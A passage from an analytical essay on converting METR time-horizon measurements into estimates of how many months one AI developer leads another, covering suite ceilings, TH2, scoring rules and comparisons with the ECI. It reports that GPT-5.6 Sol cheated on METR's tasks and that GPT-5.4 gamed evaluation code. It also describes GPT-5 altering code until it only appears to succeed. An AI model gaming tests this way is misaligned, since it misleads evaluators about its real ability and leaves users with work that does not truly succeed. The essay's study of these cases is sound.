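The next table converts the gaps between Mythos Preview and three earlier models into months, using the estimate for Mythos Preview and both ends of its interval. It uses TH2's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, which lies between TH1.1's rates since 2023 (4.3 months) and since 2024 (2.9 months). The conversions leave out the time between releases.

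| Model | Horizon | If Mythos Preview is at 8.5 hours | At 16 hours | At 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4 hours | 4.8 months behind | 8.0 months behind | 14.5 months behind |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 months behind | 5.2 months behind | 11.6 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.8 months ahead | 1.5 months behind | 7.9 months behind |

Under METR's wording, the 16-hour column is a minimum. If the true horizon is longer, entering 16 hours into the formula as an ordinary estimate will give a lead that is too short, and the result will not reveal the error.

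Mythos Preview's horizon could also be below the minimum, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours, well below Opus 4.6's estimate. Mythos Preview is very probably the stronger model, given its results on other benchmarks, but the time horizons alone don't establish this.

A minimum estimate of the lead is still useful in the debate about slowing down. If a developer can slow down by up to the length of its lead, then a lead of at least five months allows a slowdown of up to five months. The developer can't learn from TH1.1 whether it could slow down by twelve.

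The calendar lag avoids this problem as long as the follower's horizon is well inside the suite's range. Suppose a developer released a model with a five-hour horizon in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4.9 hours in November 2025, so the follower would be about six months behind. The lag would be the same whether Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours or 160, because it depends only on the follower's horizon and the record of earlier leaders.

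This stops working once the follower passes the limit too. If a Chinese developer released a model in October 2026 and METR put its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", its calendar lag would be at most about six months, because the first model METR placed there was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The lag could also be zero, or the new model could be the leader. The trend conversion would give no estimate, because neither model's exact horizon would be known.

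The limit also affects estimates of the doubling time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours, horizons doubled every 3.6 months over that period. If it is 55 hours, they doubled every two months, and if it is 8.5 hours, every six months. In April, Lee similarly wrote of Opus 4.6 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. An unreliable estimate for one leading model can't shift a trend fitted to a dozen models that far, but the newest models have the most influence on any estimate of the current pace, and METR's measurements of them are the least reliable.

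### How the scoring rule decides GPT-5.6 Sol's rank

Whether a model passes the limit can depend on how its runs are scored, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that cheated on METR's tasks unusually often. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Compared with Opus 4.6 |
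|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | level |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 9 months ahead |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given | over 16 months ahead |

The highest and lowest results are about 4.6 doublings apart. That is about 16 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or almost 20 at TH1.1's slower rate since 2023. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly on a par with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Under either of the other rules, it would have the longest horizon METR had reported for any model, so the choice of scoring rule alone determines which developer leads.

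The results differ so much because the cheating affected several long tasks that are important for estimating the curve. Counting those runs as failures lowers the curve at the long end. Counting them as successes leaves little data to lower it, so it crosses 50 percent at about nine times the length of the longest task. Discarding them leaves METR with no data for several informative long tasks, where the curve needs data most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

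METR has a good reason to count a run with cheating as a failure, as its standard rule does. Someone who wants a faster program has no use for a model that finds the expected answer and copies it, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. The rule can still understate the ability of such a model, and reviewers can be too strict. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which researchers found that agents had lost credit for aiming at a score threshold set in the instructions.

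A fair comparison would apply the same rule to both models, but the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 come from METR's standard rule, while the 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol count cheating as success. Opus 4.6's horizon might also rise if METR counted its cheating as success, though probably by less, given how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that METR's time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits counted. The article is labeled as AI-generated, so its figures may be unreliable. If they are right, GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.4 by one doubling (under four months) when cheating counts as failure and by more than four doublings (almost 16 months) when it counts as success. The lead varies this much even though each comparison applies the same rule to both models.

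METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is reasonable, and it fits the 11.3-hour figure much better than the 270-hour one. But because METR relied on other tests to place the model, a lead calculated from the 11.3-hour figure is not much of an independent check on what those tests show.

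### What TH2 adds

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues presented TH2, METR's answer to the shortage of long tasks. Its longest tasks take people about 200 hours, compared with 30 hours in TH1.1. According to Newsroom America, METR added longer tasks of the original kind and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgment and on which models do much worse than on coding. Because these tasks were added, the shorter ones probably remain, so a weaker follower could still have its time horizon measured on the same suite as the leader.

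METR has timed people on only a few of the long tasks because doing so takes so many hours of work. Having three people each complete one 200-hour task would take 600 hours. Four such tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as the 2,529 hours of human work that Kwa and colleagues collected for all of TH1. The actual total would be higher, because only about half of the attempts on TH1's longer tasks succeeded, and a person who gives up after four weeks provides no completion time.

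Most of the long human times on TH2 are therefore estimates. As on TH1.1, the main risk in measuring a lead is an error that affects only the longest tasks. If estimators overestimated the length of every task above 40 hours by a factor of two, a leader with a true horizon of 60 hours would appear to have one of about 120 hours, while the measured horizon of a follower at ten hours would hardly change. The measured lead would then be 3.6 months too long. Checking for such an error requires people to do the long tasks, which METR can rarely afford.

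### Whether TH2 restores a usable lead

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That account gives no success rate, but METR's headline figures usually use 50 percent. A horizon of about 40 hours would be longer than every task in TH1.1 but well within the range of TH2. Because TH2 would have tasks both shorter and longer than the leader's horizon, a follower's lag could again be estimated with a margin of error in both directions.

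TH2 measures the lead better when the follower is far behind. If METR ran a Chinese model on TH2 and found a horizon of five hours, GPT-6 Astra would be three doublings ahead, or about 11 months. TH1.1 could only have shown a lead of at least six months, because it could not measure the leader's horizon beyond 16 hours.

TH2 helps much less in comparing the newest models with each other. A description like "about a work week" could cover horizons from 30 to 50 hours, and models at those two ends would be 2.7 months apart. Even exact estimates may not separate such models. If TH2's intervals are as wide as TH1.1's were for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, one model's horizon has to be about 2.8 times the other's to rule out a tie. GPT-6 Astra at 40 hours would then be clearly ahead only of models below about 14 hours. TH2 probably has many more tasks in the relevant range than TH1.1 had for Mythos Preview,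 but because it uses estimated human times, its intervals are unlikely to be much narrower than those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

Both models also need to be measured on TH2. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon on TH2 is 1.7 doublings longer than Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on TH1.1, or a little over six months of progress. Some of that gap could come from the change of suite, since GPT-5's measured horizon rose when the suite changed from TH1 to TH1.1.

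### How long TH2 will last

How long a suite lasts depends on the distance between the leader's horizon and the top of the suite:

$$\text{time left} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{T_{\max}}{H_L}\right)$$

Here $T_{\max}$ is the length of the longest tasks, $H_L$ is the leader's horizon and $D$ is the doubling time. The leader's horizon must double 2.3 times to grow from 40 hours to 200. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes a little over eight months from November 2026, so the horizon reaches 200 hours in July 2027. METR's naive extrapolation gives the same month. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time is 2.1 to 4.9 months, which puts the date between April and November 2027.

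Leads will probably become unreliable some time before that. TH1.1's longest task takes 30 hours, but METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, about half that length. If the same proportion held for TH2, its limit would be a little over 100 hours, and the leader would reach it in about five months, in the spring of 2027. The proportion could be higher for TH2 if METR included more tasks near the top of the range.

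Adding longer tasks also keeps the tests useful for less time than the tasks' length suggests. Going from 30-hour to 200-hour tasks is an almost sevenfold increase, but at the current pace it covers less than ten months of progress. Another increase of the same proportion would need tasks of about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work for one person. Nobody is likely to time people on many tasks that long, so METR would have to rely almost entirely on estimates.

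METR has also begun to test a way of comparing models that doesn't need tasks longer than the models can do. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model.

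People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the script's running time is a continuous score, a stronger model can keep improving it, at least until the script is about as fast as it can be. Both models also work on the same task for the same number of hours, so an error in the estimated human time can't distort the comparison.

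The result comes from a pilot on one task, and METR publishes such notes with less review than its full research posts. The pilot also measures how much a model helps a person, which may not reflect what the model can do alone. To convert the speed-up of 1.8 into a lead in months, METR would need to measure the speed-up for a series of models released over time and fit a trend, as it does for the horizons.

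## Whether one doubling means the same at every length and in every kind of work

Converting a ratio of time horizons into months of lead assumes that every doubling counts the same, whether from three minutes to six or from three hours to six. METR's curve builds in this assumption because it measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human needs, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. But a doubling may count for more at some task lengths than at others, and in some kinds of work than in others.

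### Tasks between two and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's results for 26 models and the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced the straight line between human time and difficulty with a curve that can bend:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is a model's chance of success, α is its ability and *t* is the human time. All 26 models share the slope β and the function *f*, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's assumption is the special case in which *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of short joined pieces. They required only that it never falls, so a longer task can't count as easier than a shorter one.

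A second version uses item response theory, the method behind the ECI. It gives each task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than the time humans need for it suggests. Tasks in the same family can deviate from that expected difficulty together, and repeated runs of one task count for less than runs of different tasks.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested predictions on tasks left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They scored the predictions in four ways. Two scores compare the predicted chance of success with what happened, and two check whether successes and failures fall on the correct side of a model's 50 or 80 percent horizon. With three ways of weighting the tasks, this gave 12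 scores, and both new versions did better than the straight line on all of them.

The fitted curve is close to straight at most lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The lag formula gives both rises the same value, 435 days, because each is 3.3 doublings at 131 days per doubling. If, for illustration, a doubling inside the flat range took only a quarter of the improvement needed elsewhere, and the leading models improved steadily, that doubling would also take a quarter of the time.

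| Follower's horizon | Leader's horizon | Doublings | Lag by the formula | Time the leader needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.3 | 435 days | 109 days |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 3.3 | 435 days | 435 days |

In the first row, the formula makes the lag four times too long.

The straight line and the two new versions give nearly the same results for the strongest models. Most of the improvement in the scores came from six models of the GPT-4 era. The flat range could still affect weak followers, since it ends at half an hour and Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon is probably between half an hour and two hours.

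Even for the older models, METR's published figures are safer to use than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian took each leading model's ability α from their second version and rescaled it to minutes. The results matched METR's horizons almost exactly, sharing 99.6 percent of the variation. METR fits its line to tasks of every length, so the flat range only slightly affects any one model's figure. A tenfold ratio low on METR's chart therefore represents about as much improvement as a tenfold ratio higher up. The figures are less reliable when taken literally, since a model listed at ten minutes may not succeed on half of all ten-minute tasks.

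For measuring a lead, then, METR's cruder horizons work better than the corrected ones. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this is a coincidence and would not have happened if the curve had bent further from a straight line. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the line. TH2's tasks run to 200 hours, and there might be another flat range above 30. If it lay between 40 and 160 hours and were as easy to cross as the one assumed in the table, a leader would need about two months to cross it, while the formula would give two doublings, or almost nine months. In a steep range, the formula would underestimate the time instead. A fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal either kind of range.

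### Equal steps and dated months

Even if difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, each doubling would not necessarily represent the same gain in capability. Physics gives a degree of temperature the same meaning at every point on the scale, but no theory does this for AI capability. On a benchmark, going from 40 to 50 percent might take a smaller or larger improvement than going from 85 to 95 percent.

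The ECI has the same problem, though less obviously. The size of its steps depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and would leave the models in nearly the same order, but it would change the distances between them.

How large a gain in time horizon looks depends on whether it is counted in hours or in doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4.9 hours and Opus 4.6 has one of 12 hours. In hours, the step between them is larger than all the progress from the first computer program to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it is 1.3, compared with more than six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

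Doublings are the more sensible unit because human times tend to differ by multiples. One person may take three times as long as another on the same task, and harder tasks tend to multiply the time people need. This pattern in human times makes a logarithmic scale convenient, but it doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount to what an AI can do.

A lead expressed in months seems to avoid the problem, because to say that a follower is six months behind, we only need to know which models are better than it and when they came out. All the scales above give at least roughly the same ranking of models.

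The calendar lag depends little on whether one doubling means the same at every length. Claude Opus 4's lag was between 36 and 87 days, because o3, released 36 days earlier, had a longer time horizon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 87 days earlier, had a shorter one. The choice of scale affects only the estimate within that range, which is 49 days with linear interpolation in doublings and 53 days with linear interpolation in minutes.

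The trend conversion assumes that each doubling took the same number of days. This requires more than an ordering, but it doesn't require doublings to be equal steps of capability. Among the three pairs of leading models compared earlier, a doubling took anywhere from 90 to 188 days, though measurement error explains some of that spread. The calendar lag doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't multiply by a rate.

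Ordering is enough to tell how far behind a follower is, but not to estimate its time to parity, which matters most in the debate about slowing down. A follower's past doublings predict its future ones only if the doublings ahead are about as hard as those behind. In the first row of the table above, a follower that improved as fast as the leader had would catch up in 109 days, but the formula gives more than a year.

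The ordering itself also has to be stable, and it can change with the success rate and with the kind of work.

### The same pair at 50 and at 80 percent

On TH1, Opus 4.5 was well ahead of GPT-5 at 50 percent success but almost level with it at 80 percent, and The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 stands out mainly on longer tasks. The table converts both gaps into days using TH1's doubling time of 108.9 days. The last row extends the two fitted curves to 99 percent success, for which METR publishes no figures.

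| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 137 minutes | 289 minutes | 117 days ahead |
| 80 percent | 25 minutes | 27 minutes | 12 days ahead |
| 99 percent (extrapolated) | 29 seconds | 7 seconds | about 230 days behind |

The last row is not a reliable estimate, because METR's curves fit poorly on very short tasks. It does show that two curves with different slopes must cross, and that the leader changes where they cross.

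A simple model of failure implies that this shouldn't happen. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50 percent horizon *h* is the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so a model that succeeds on half of its one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of its two-hour tasks. This pattern can arise when a task has many steps and a mistake at any one of them can ruin the whole attempt.

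Under this model, the 80 percent horizon is always 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of it. Because these fractions are the same for every AI model, the ratio between two models' horizons doesn't depend on the success rate. A lead of one doubling at 50 percent is also one doubling at 80 and 99 percent, which is the condition for describing the gap with one number.

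The model roughly held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had measured 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. The model holds less well for the later GPT-5, with a predicted 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes and a measured one of 25, and for Opus 4.5, with 93 minutes predicted and 27 measured.

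Ord suggests that results might deviate in this direction because some tasks are easier than others per minute of human time, with a failure rate that is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Averaging over such tasks gives a curve that falls quickly at first and then flattens out. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

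Suppose a model has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 40 minutes on the other half. Its 50 percent horizon is about 2 hours 25 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is 28 minutes, close to GPT-5's figures. A new model has a half-life of 100 hours on the first half and is no better on the second. Its 50 percent horizon rises to 3 hours 34 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon rises by only one minute. The new model is more than half a doubling ahead at 50 percent and almost level at 80 percent, because all of its progress is on tasks that the old model already did well.

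Which success rate to use depends on the purpose. If a developer wants an agent to work unsupervised, the 80 percent gap is more relevant, and by that measure Opus 4.5 was hardly ahead of GPT-5, at 27 minutes to 25. If a person can easily check the result and discard failures, the 50 percent gap is a better guide. The 80 percent figures rest on more tasks, because the suite has more short tasks than long ones. However, both figures lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a human needs is a poor indicator of difficulty.

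Noise in the slopes may also explain some of the disagreement between the two rates. Giving all models the same slope would remove that noise, but it would also hide a real difference if Opus 4.5's progress was concentrated on certain tasks.

### Doubling times in other kinds of work

In 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks to see whether the trend on its own tasks was typical. For each benchmark, it needed scores for many models and an estimate of how long the questions take people. It then fitted the same kind of curve as before, adjusting for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

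For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On Mock AIME, a set of mathematics contest problems, the doubling time was about three months. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure by a different method, doubled about every 20 months. None of the domains showed progress slower than exponential.

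A fourfold gap in time horizon between two developers corresponds to a lead of about six months in contest mathematics, eight months in software engineering at four months per doubling, and 40 months in self-driving. A doubling time from METR's software tasks is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating a lead in self-driving, or the reverse.

Horizons can also differ widely while growing at similar rates. When AI models operated a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the software and reasoning domains, but those horizons doubled about as fast. METR puts this work about two years behind the rest. Bad tools are one possible cause, since 75 percent of the failures on OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, came from inaccurate mouse clicks. A developer that fixed the clicking might gain several doublings at once without much improvement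 in the underlying model.

How steeply success falls with length also matters, and it varies between domains. On the video benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, its odds of success fall by about 13 percent with each doubling of video length. GPT-5's odds of success on METR's tasks fall by a little over 40 percent with each doubling of task length.

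Suppose a rival has 20 percent better odds of success on every question. On Video-MME, that advantage equals 1.3 doublings, or five months at four months per doubling. With GPT-5's slope on METR's tasks, the same advantage equals 0.3 doublings, or a little over one month. The lead is four times as long on Video-MME only because video length hardly affects difficulty.

METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28 for more than half of the models. Video-MME fails this test. METR suspects this is because a longer video doesn't add steps to the question, and so doesn't add chances to fail. Price didn't work as a substitute for time on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where a job's price had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

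These domain figures are much rougher than METR's own horizons. Many are extrapolated beyond the length of the benchmark's tasks, and some of the human times are guesses. For Mock AIME, the author assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If a benchmark published only an overall score, METR used the slope from its own tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a steeper slope, this made the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini look much longer than it was.

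The kind of work can also change with length inside a single suite. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only six tasks on TH1 took people two to four hours, and most were contests to break into a computer system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed none of them. The post suggests that Anthropic may have held back on hacking skills for safety reasons, and it recommends that anyone who wants a longer horizon train on such contests. The resulting lead in doublings would reflect only that skill, and only on tasks of that length.

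### Realistic tasks, costly tasks and judgment

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. The AI doesn't work with or against other agents, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what of substance we can learn from the benchmark.

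Kwa and colleagues tried to measure part of this difference by rating each task's messiness from 0 to 16. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Within that range, the results were much the same for tidier and messier tasks. Lee adds that in real workplaces, the goal of a task may change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the task was done well.

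That criticism weakens the horizon more as a measure of what models can do in real jobs than as a measure of the gap between two models. If messy conditions cut both models' horizons to a tenth of their length, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the lead in doublings. The lead changes only if messiness hurts one model more than the other. That could well happen, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. A developer that relies on it more heavily would gain more on METR's tasks than on messy ones.

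Expensive work is a partial test of whether a doubling always means the same thing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each one percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Both contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

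Six AI models then had up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimized version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and METR stresses that the human cost behind them is very uncertain.

The formula for the lag doesn't work on this scale, because no number of doublings leads from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 contributed nothing on this task, although it had a horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks. We can still rank GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of the two older models and use release dates to estimate the length of their lead.

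Work that depends on judgment is even harder to measure on a scale. In November 2026, METR published results from tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been cautious about claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work is needed.

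Every model got the same result on the test-design task, so it can't show which developer is ahead. One developer's model may be much closer than the others to a useful design, but the ratings wouldn't show this until it produced one. The philosophical task is better suited to measuring a lead, because models can fall short of people by different amounts. Ranking models by that shortfall and comparing their release dates would give a calendar lag for judgment, which could be months longer or shorter than the lag on software.

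## Whether horizon gaps agree with other measures of a lead

If time horizons reflect wider capability, two models that are far apart on METR's tasks should also be far apart on other tests. To check this, we need pairs of models that have both a METR horizon and another score, the most useful of which is the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, so we can convert a gap on either measure into doublings and then into days.

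### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, so release dates don't complicate the comparison. METR first estimated time horizons of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which put Anthropic five months ahead. On the ECI, the two models were about level, with Opus 4.6 at 155.6 points and GPT-5.3-Codex at 155.9.

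The table shows how the gap changes with the measure. It uses a time horizon that doubles every 131 days, the rate since 2023 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon, first published | 14.5 h | 6.5 h | 152 days |
| 50 percent horizon, corrected in March | 12.0 h | 5.8 h | 137 days |
| 50 percent horizon, private tasks only | 7.2 h | about 5.8 h | about 40 days |
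| 80 percent horizon, first published | 63 min | 47 min | 55 days |
| ECI | 155.6 | 155.9 | 8 days behind |

The March correction took only two weeks off the lead, because it shortened both horizons. Leaving out the public tasks has a much larger effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives no private-task figure for GPT-5.3-Codex in its text. If leaving out the public tasks changed that model's horizon by up to 10 percent in either direction, as it did for most models, Opus 4.6's lead on the private tasks would be three to nine weeks.

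Correcting for noise in the human times lowers Opus 4.6's horizon further. With that correction, four different curves put its horizon on the private tasks between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex's uncorrected 5.8 hours. The same correction would probably shorten GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon too, so Opus 4.6 isn't necessarily behind, but a tie is plausible.

The margin of error is also wide enough to include a tie. Combining the two models' confidence intervals, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, puts Opus 4.6 between about four weeks behind and 14 months ahead. The ECI result is within that range, near the lower end.

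The tie on the ECI is also uncertain, because the models had only one published benchmark in common when they came out. The ECI can still compare models tested on different benchmarks by linking them through other models tested on both, but each link adds error.

Much of Opus 4.6's advantage comes from a few RE-Bench tasks, so the evidence for a general five-month lead over OpenAI in February 2026 is weak.

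### Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on the ECI in March 2025. METR measured a June version's horizon at 39 minutes on TH1, compared with 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The gap is 1.27 doublings, or 138 days at TH1's doubling rate since 2024.

This gap is harder to explain as noise than the previous one. If Gemini's interval is as wide as o3's and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, o3's lead is between 40 and 236 days. The gap also changes little with the success rate. At 80 percent, Gemini's horizon is 9 minutes and o3's is 21 minutes, which puts o3 133 days ahead.

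However, the March record doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of o3 on the ECI, because OpenAI didn't release o3 until April. Gemini had beaten older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, whose TH1 horizons were 56 and 41 minutes. Gemini's 39 minutes is level with o1 and about two months behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap well within the margin of error. The two measures still rank the models differently, but they disagree much less than the comparison with o3 suggests.

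For the two measures to agree about o3, the model would have needed to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than six ECI points under the five-point rule. OpenAI gains about 14 points a year, so o3 would have had to add more than five months of progress to a record that was only weeks old. That isn't impossible, but the simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at the ECI's mixture of tests than at METR's.

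A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model raises its ECI by improving on several benchmarks that are difficult for other models, and raises its time horizon by succeeding more consistently at longer coding tasks. A model that is excellent at science questions and mathematics but often fails at long programming tasks would therefore have a high ECI and a short time horizon.

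Google's later models don't always look weaker on METR's tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50 percent horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes, which puts it 136 days behind Opus 4.6. But its 80 percent horizon is 1 hour 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, which puts Gemini 47 days ahead. The forecast from other benchmarks described earlier also put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead, which agrees with METR's 80 percent horizon but not its 50 percent horizon.

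### Pairs that agree

The gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is about the same on ECI and METR's time horizons. On ECI it is 5.4 points, or 1.1 doublings. METR gives only a minimum for Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon, so the 80 percent horizon is the better comparison. METR put that at 3 hours 6 minutes when it added the model in May 2026, 1.4 doublings above Opus 4.6. The estimated lead is 141 days on ECI and 185 days on the 80 percent horizon. Naam read the 80 percent horizon from the chart as about four hours, which would raise the horizon estimate to 233 days.

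Both measures also put Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which both came out in November 2025, close to equal. Donahue's combined scores for them are about one point apart, which is less than a tenth of a doubling on that scale. METR's corrected horizons are 3.7 and 4.9 hours, a gap of 0.4 doublings or 53 days.

METR made a similar comparison for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged this a small improvement in line with the trend and with the model's gains on other benchmarks. But the 95 percent interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the estimate was also compatible with a horizon well below GPT-5's or more than double it.

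Users' impressions are a cruder check on horizon gaps. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* complains that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though anyone could tell that Sonnet was much better. METR's TH1.1 estimates do put Sonnet well ahead, at 11 minutes against 3.5 for GPT-4. The errors in the two estimates are also partly correlated, so overlapping intervals are weaker evidence of a tie than the post assumes. The complaint is fairer for models a few months apart, because the differences between them are smaller than the noise.

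In other cases, users value behavior that METR's scoring can't reward. A programmer in tdo's thread on LessWrong describes giving models a task that contains a wrong assumption. GPT-5 keeps changing the code until it appears to succeed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stops and asks. The programmer prefers Sonnet's approach but suspects that it scores worse with METR. GPT-5's lead over Sonnet 4.5 on TH1 is small enough that a difference in working habits could explain it.

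### What the correlation says about a single gap

A combined benchmark score explains most of the variation in horizons across many models. It explained 85 percent in the earlier work at Epoch AI and more than 99 percent in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

Such figures sound better than they are for measuring a lead, because they describe a range of models from very weak to very strong. An index that correctly separates GPT-4 from Opus 4.6 has already explained most of the variation, even if it is poor at separating two models from the same month. The typical error in a gap predicted from the index is

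$$\text{error} = \sqrt{2}\; s\, \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the index explains, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the models' horizons, measured in doublings. The square root of two appears because a gap contains the errors of two models, which are assumed to be independent.

Time horizons range from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings. If the models are spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation $s$ is about 2.2 doublings. The typical error in a gap is then 1.2 doublings, or 158 days, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, and 0.3 doublings, or 41 days, with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

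The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differs from the ECI's prediction by 1.1 doublings. A miss of that size is ordinary if the true figure is 0.85 and very unlikely if it is 0.99. The higher figure probably doesn't apply to comparisons between companies, because it comes from Anthropic's index, which includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks. If most of the models in the plot are also Anthropic's, they probably share strengths and weaknesses that a rival's models don't have.

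The tight fit also missed on Mythos Preview, the next model METR measured, predicting an 80 percent horizon that was 0.8 doublings too long. For Claude Opus 4.7, it predicts horizons of 18.8 hours at 50 percent and 2.6 hours at 80 percent, but METR has no figures to compare with these.

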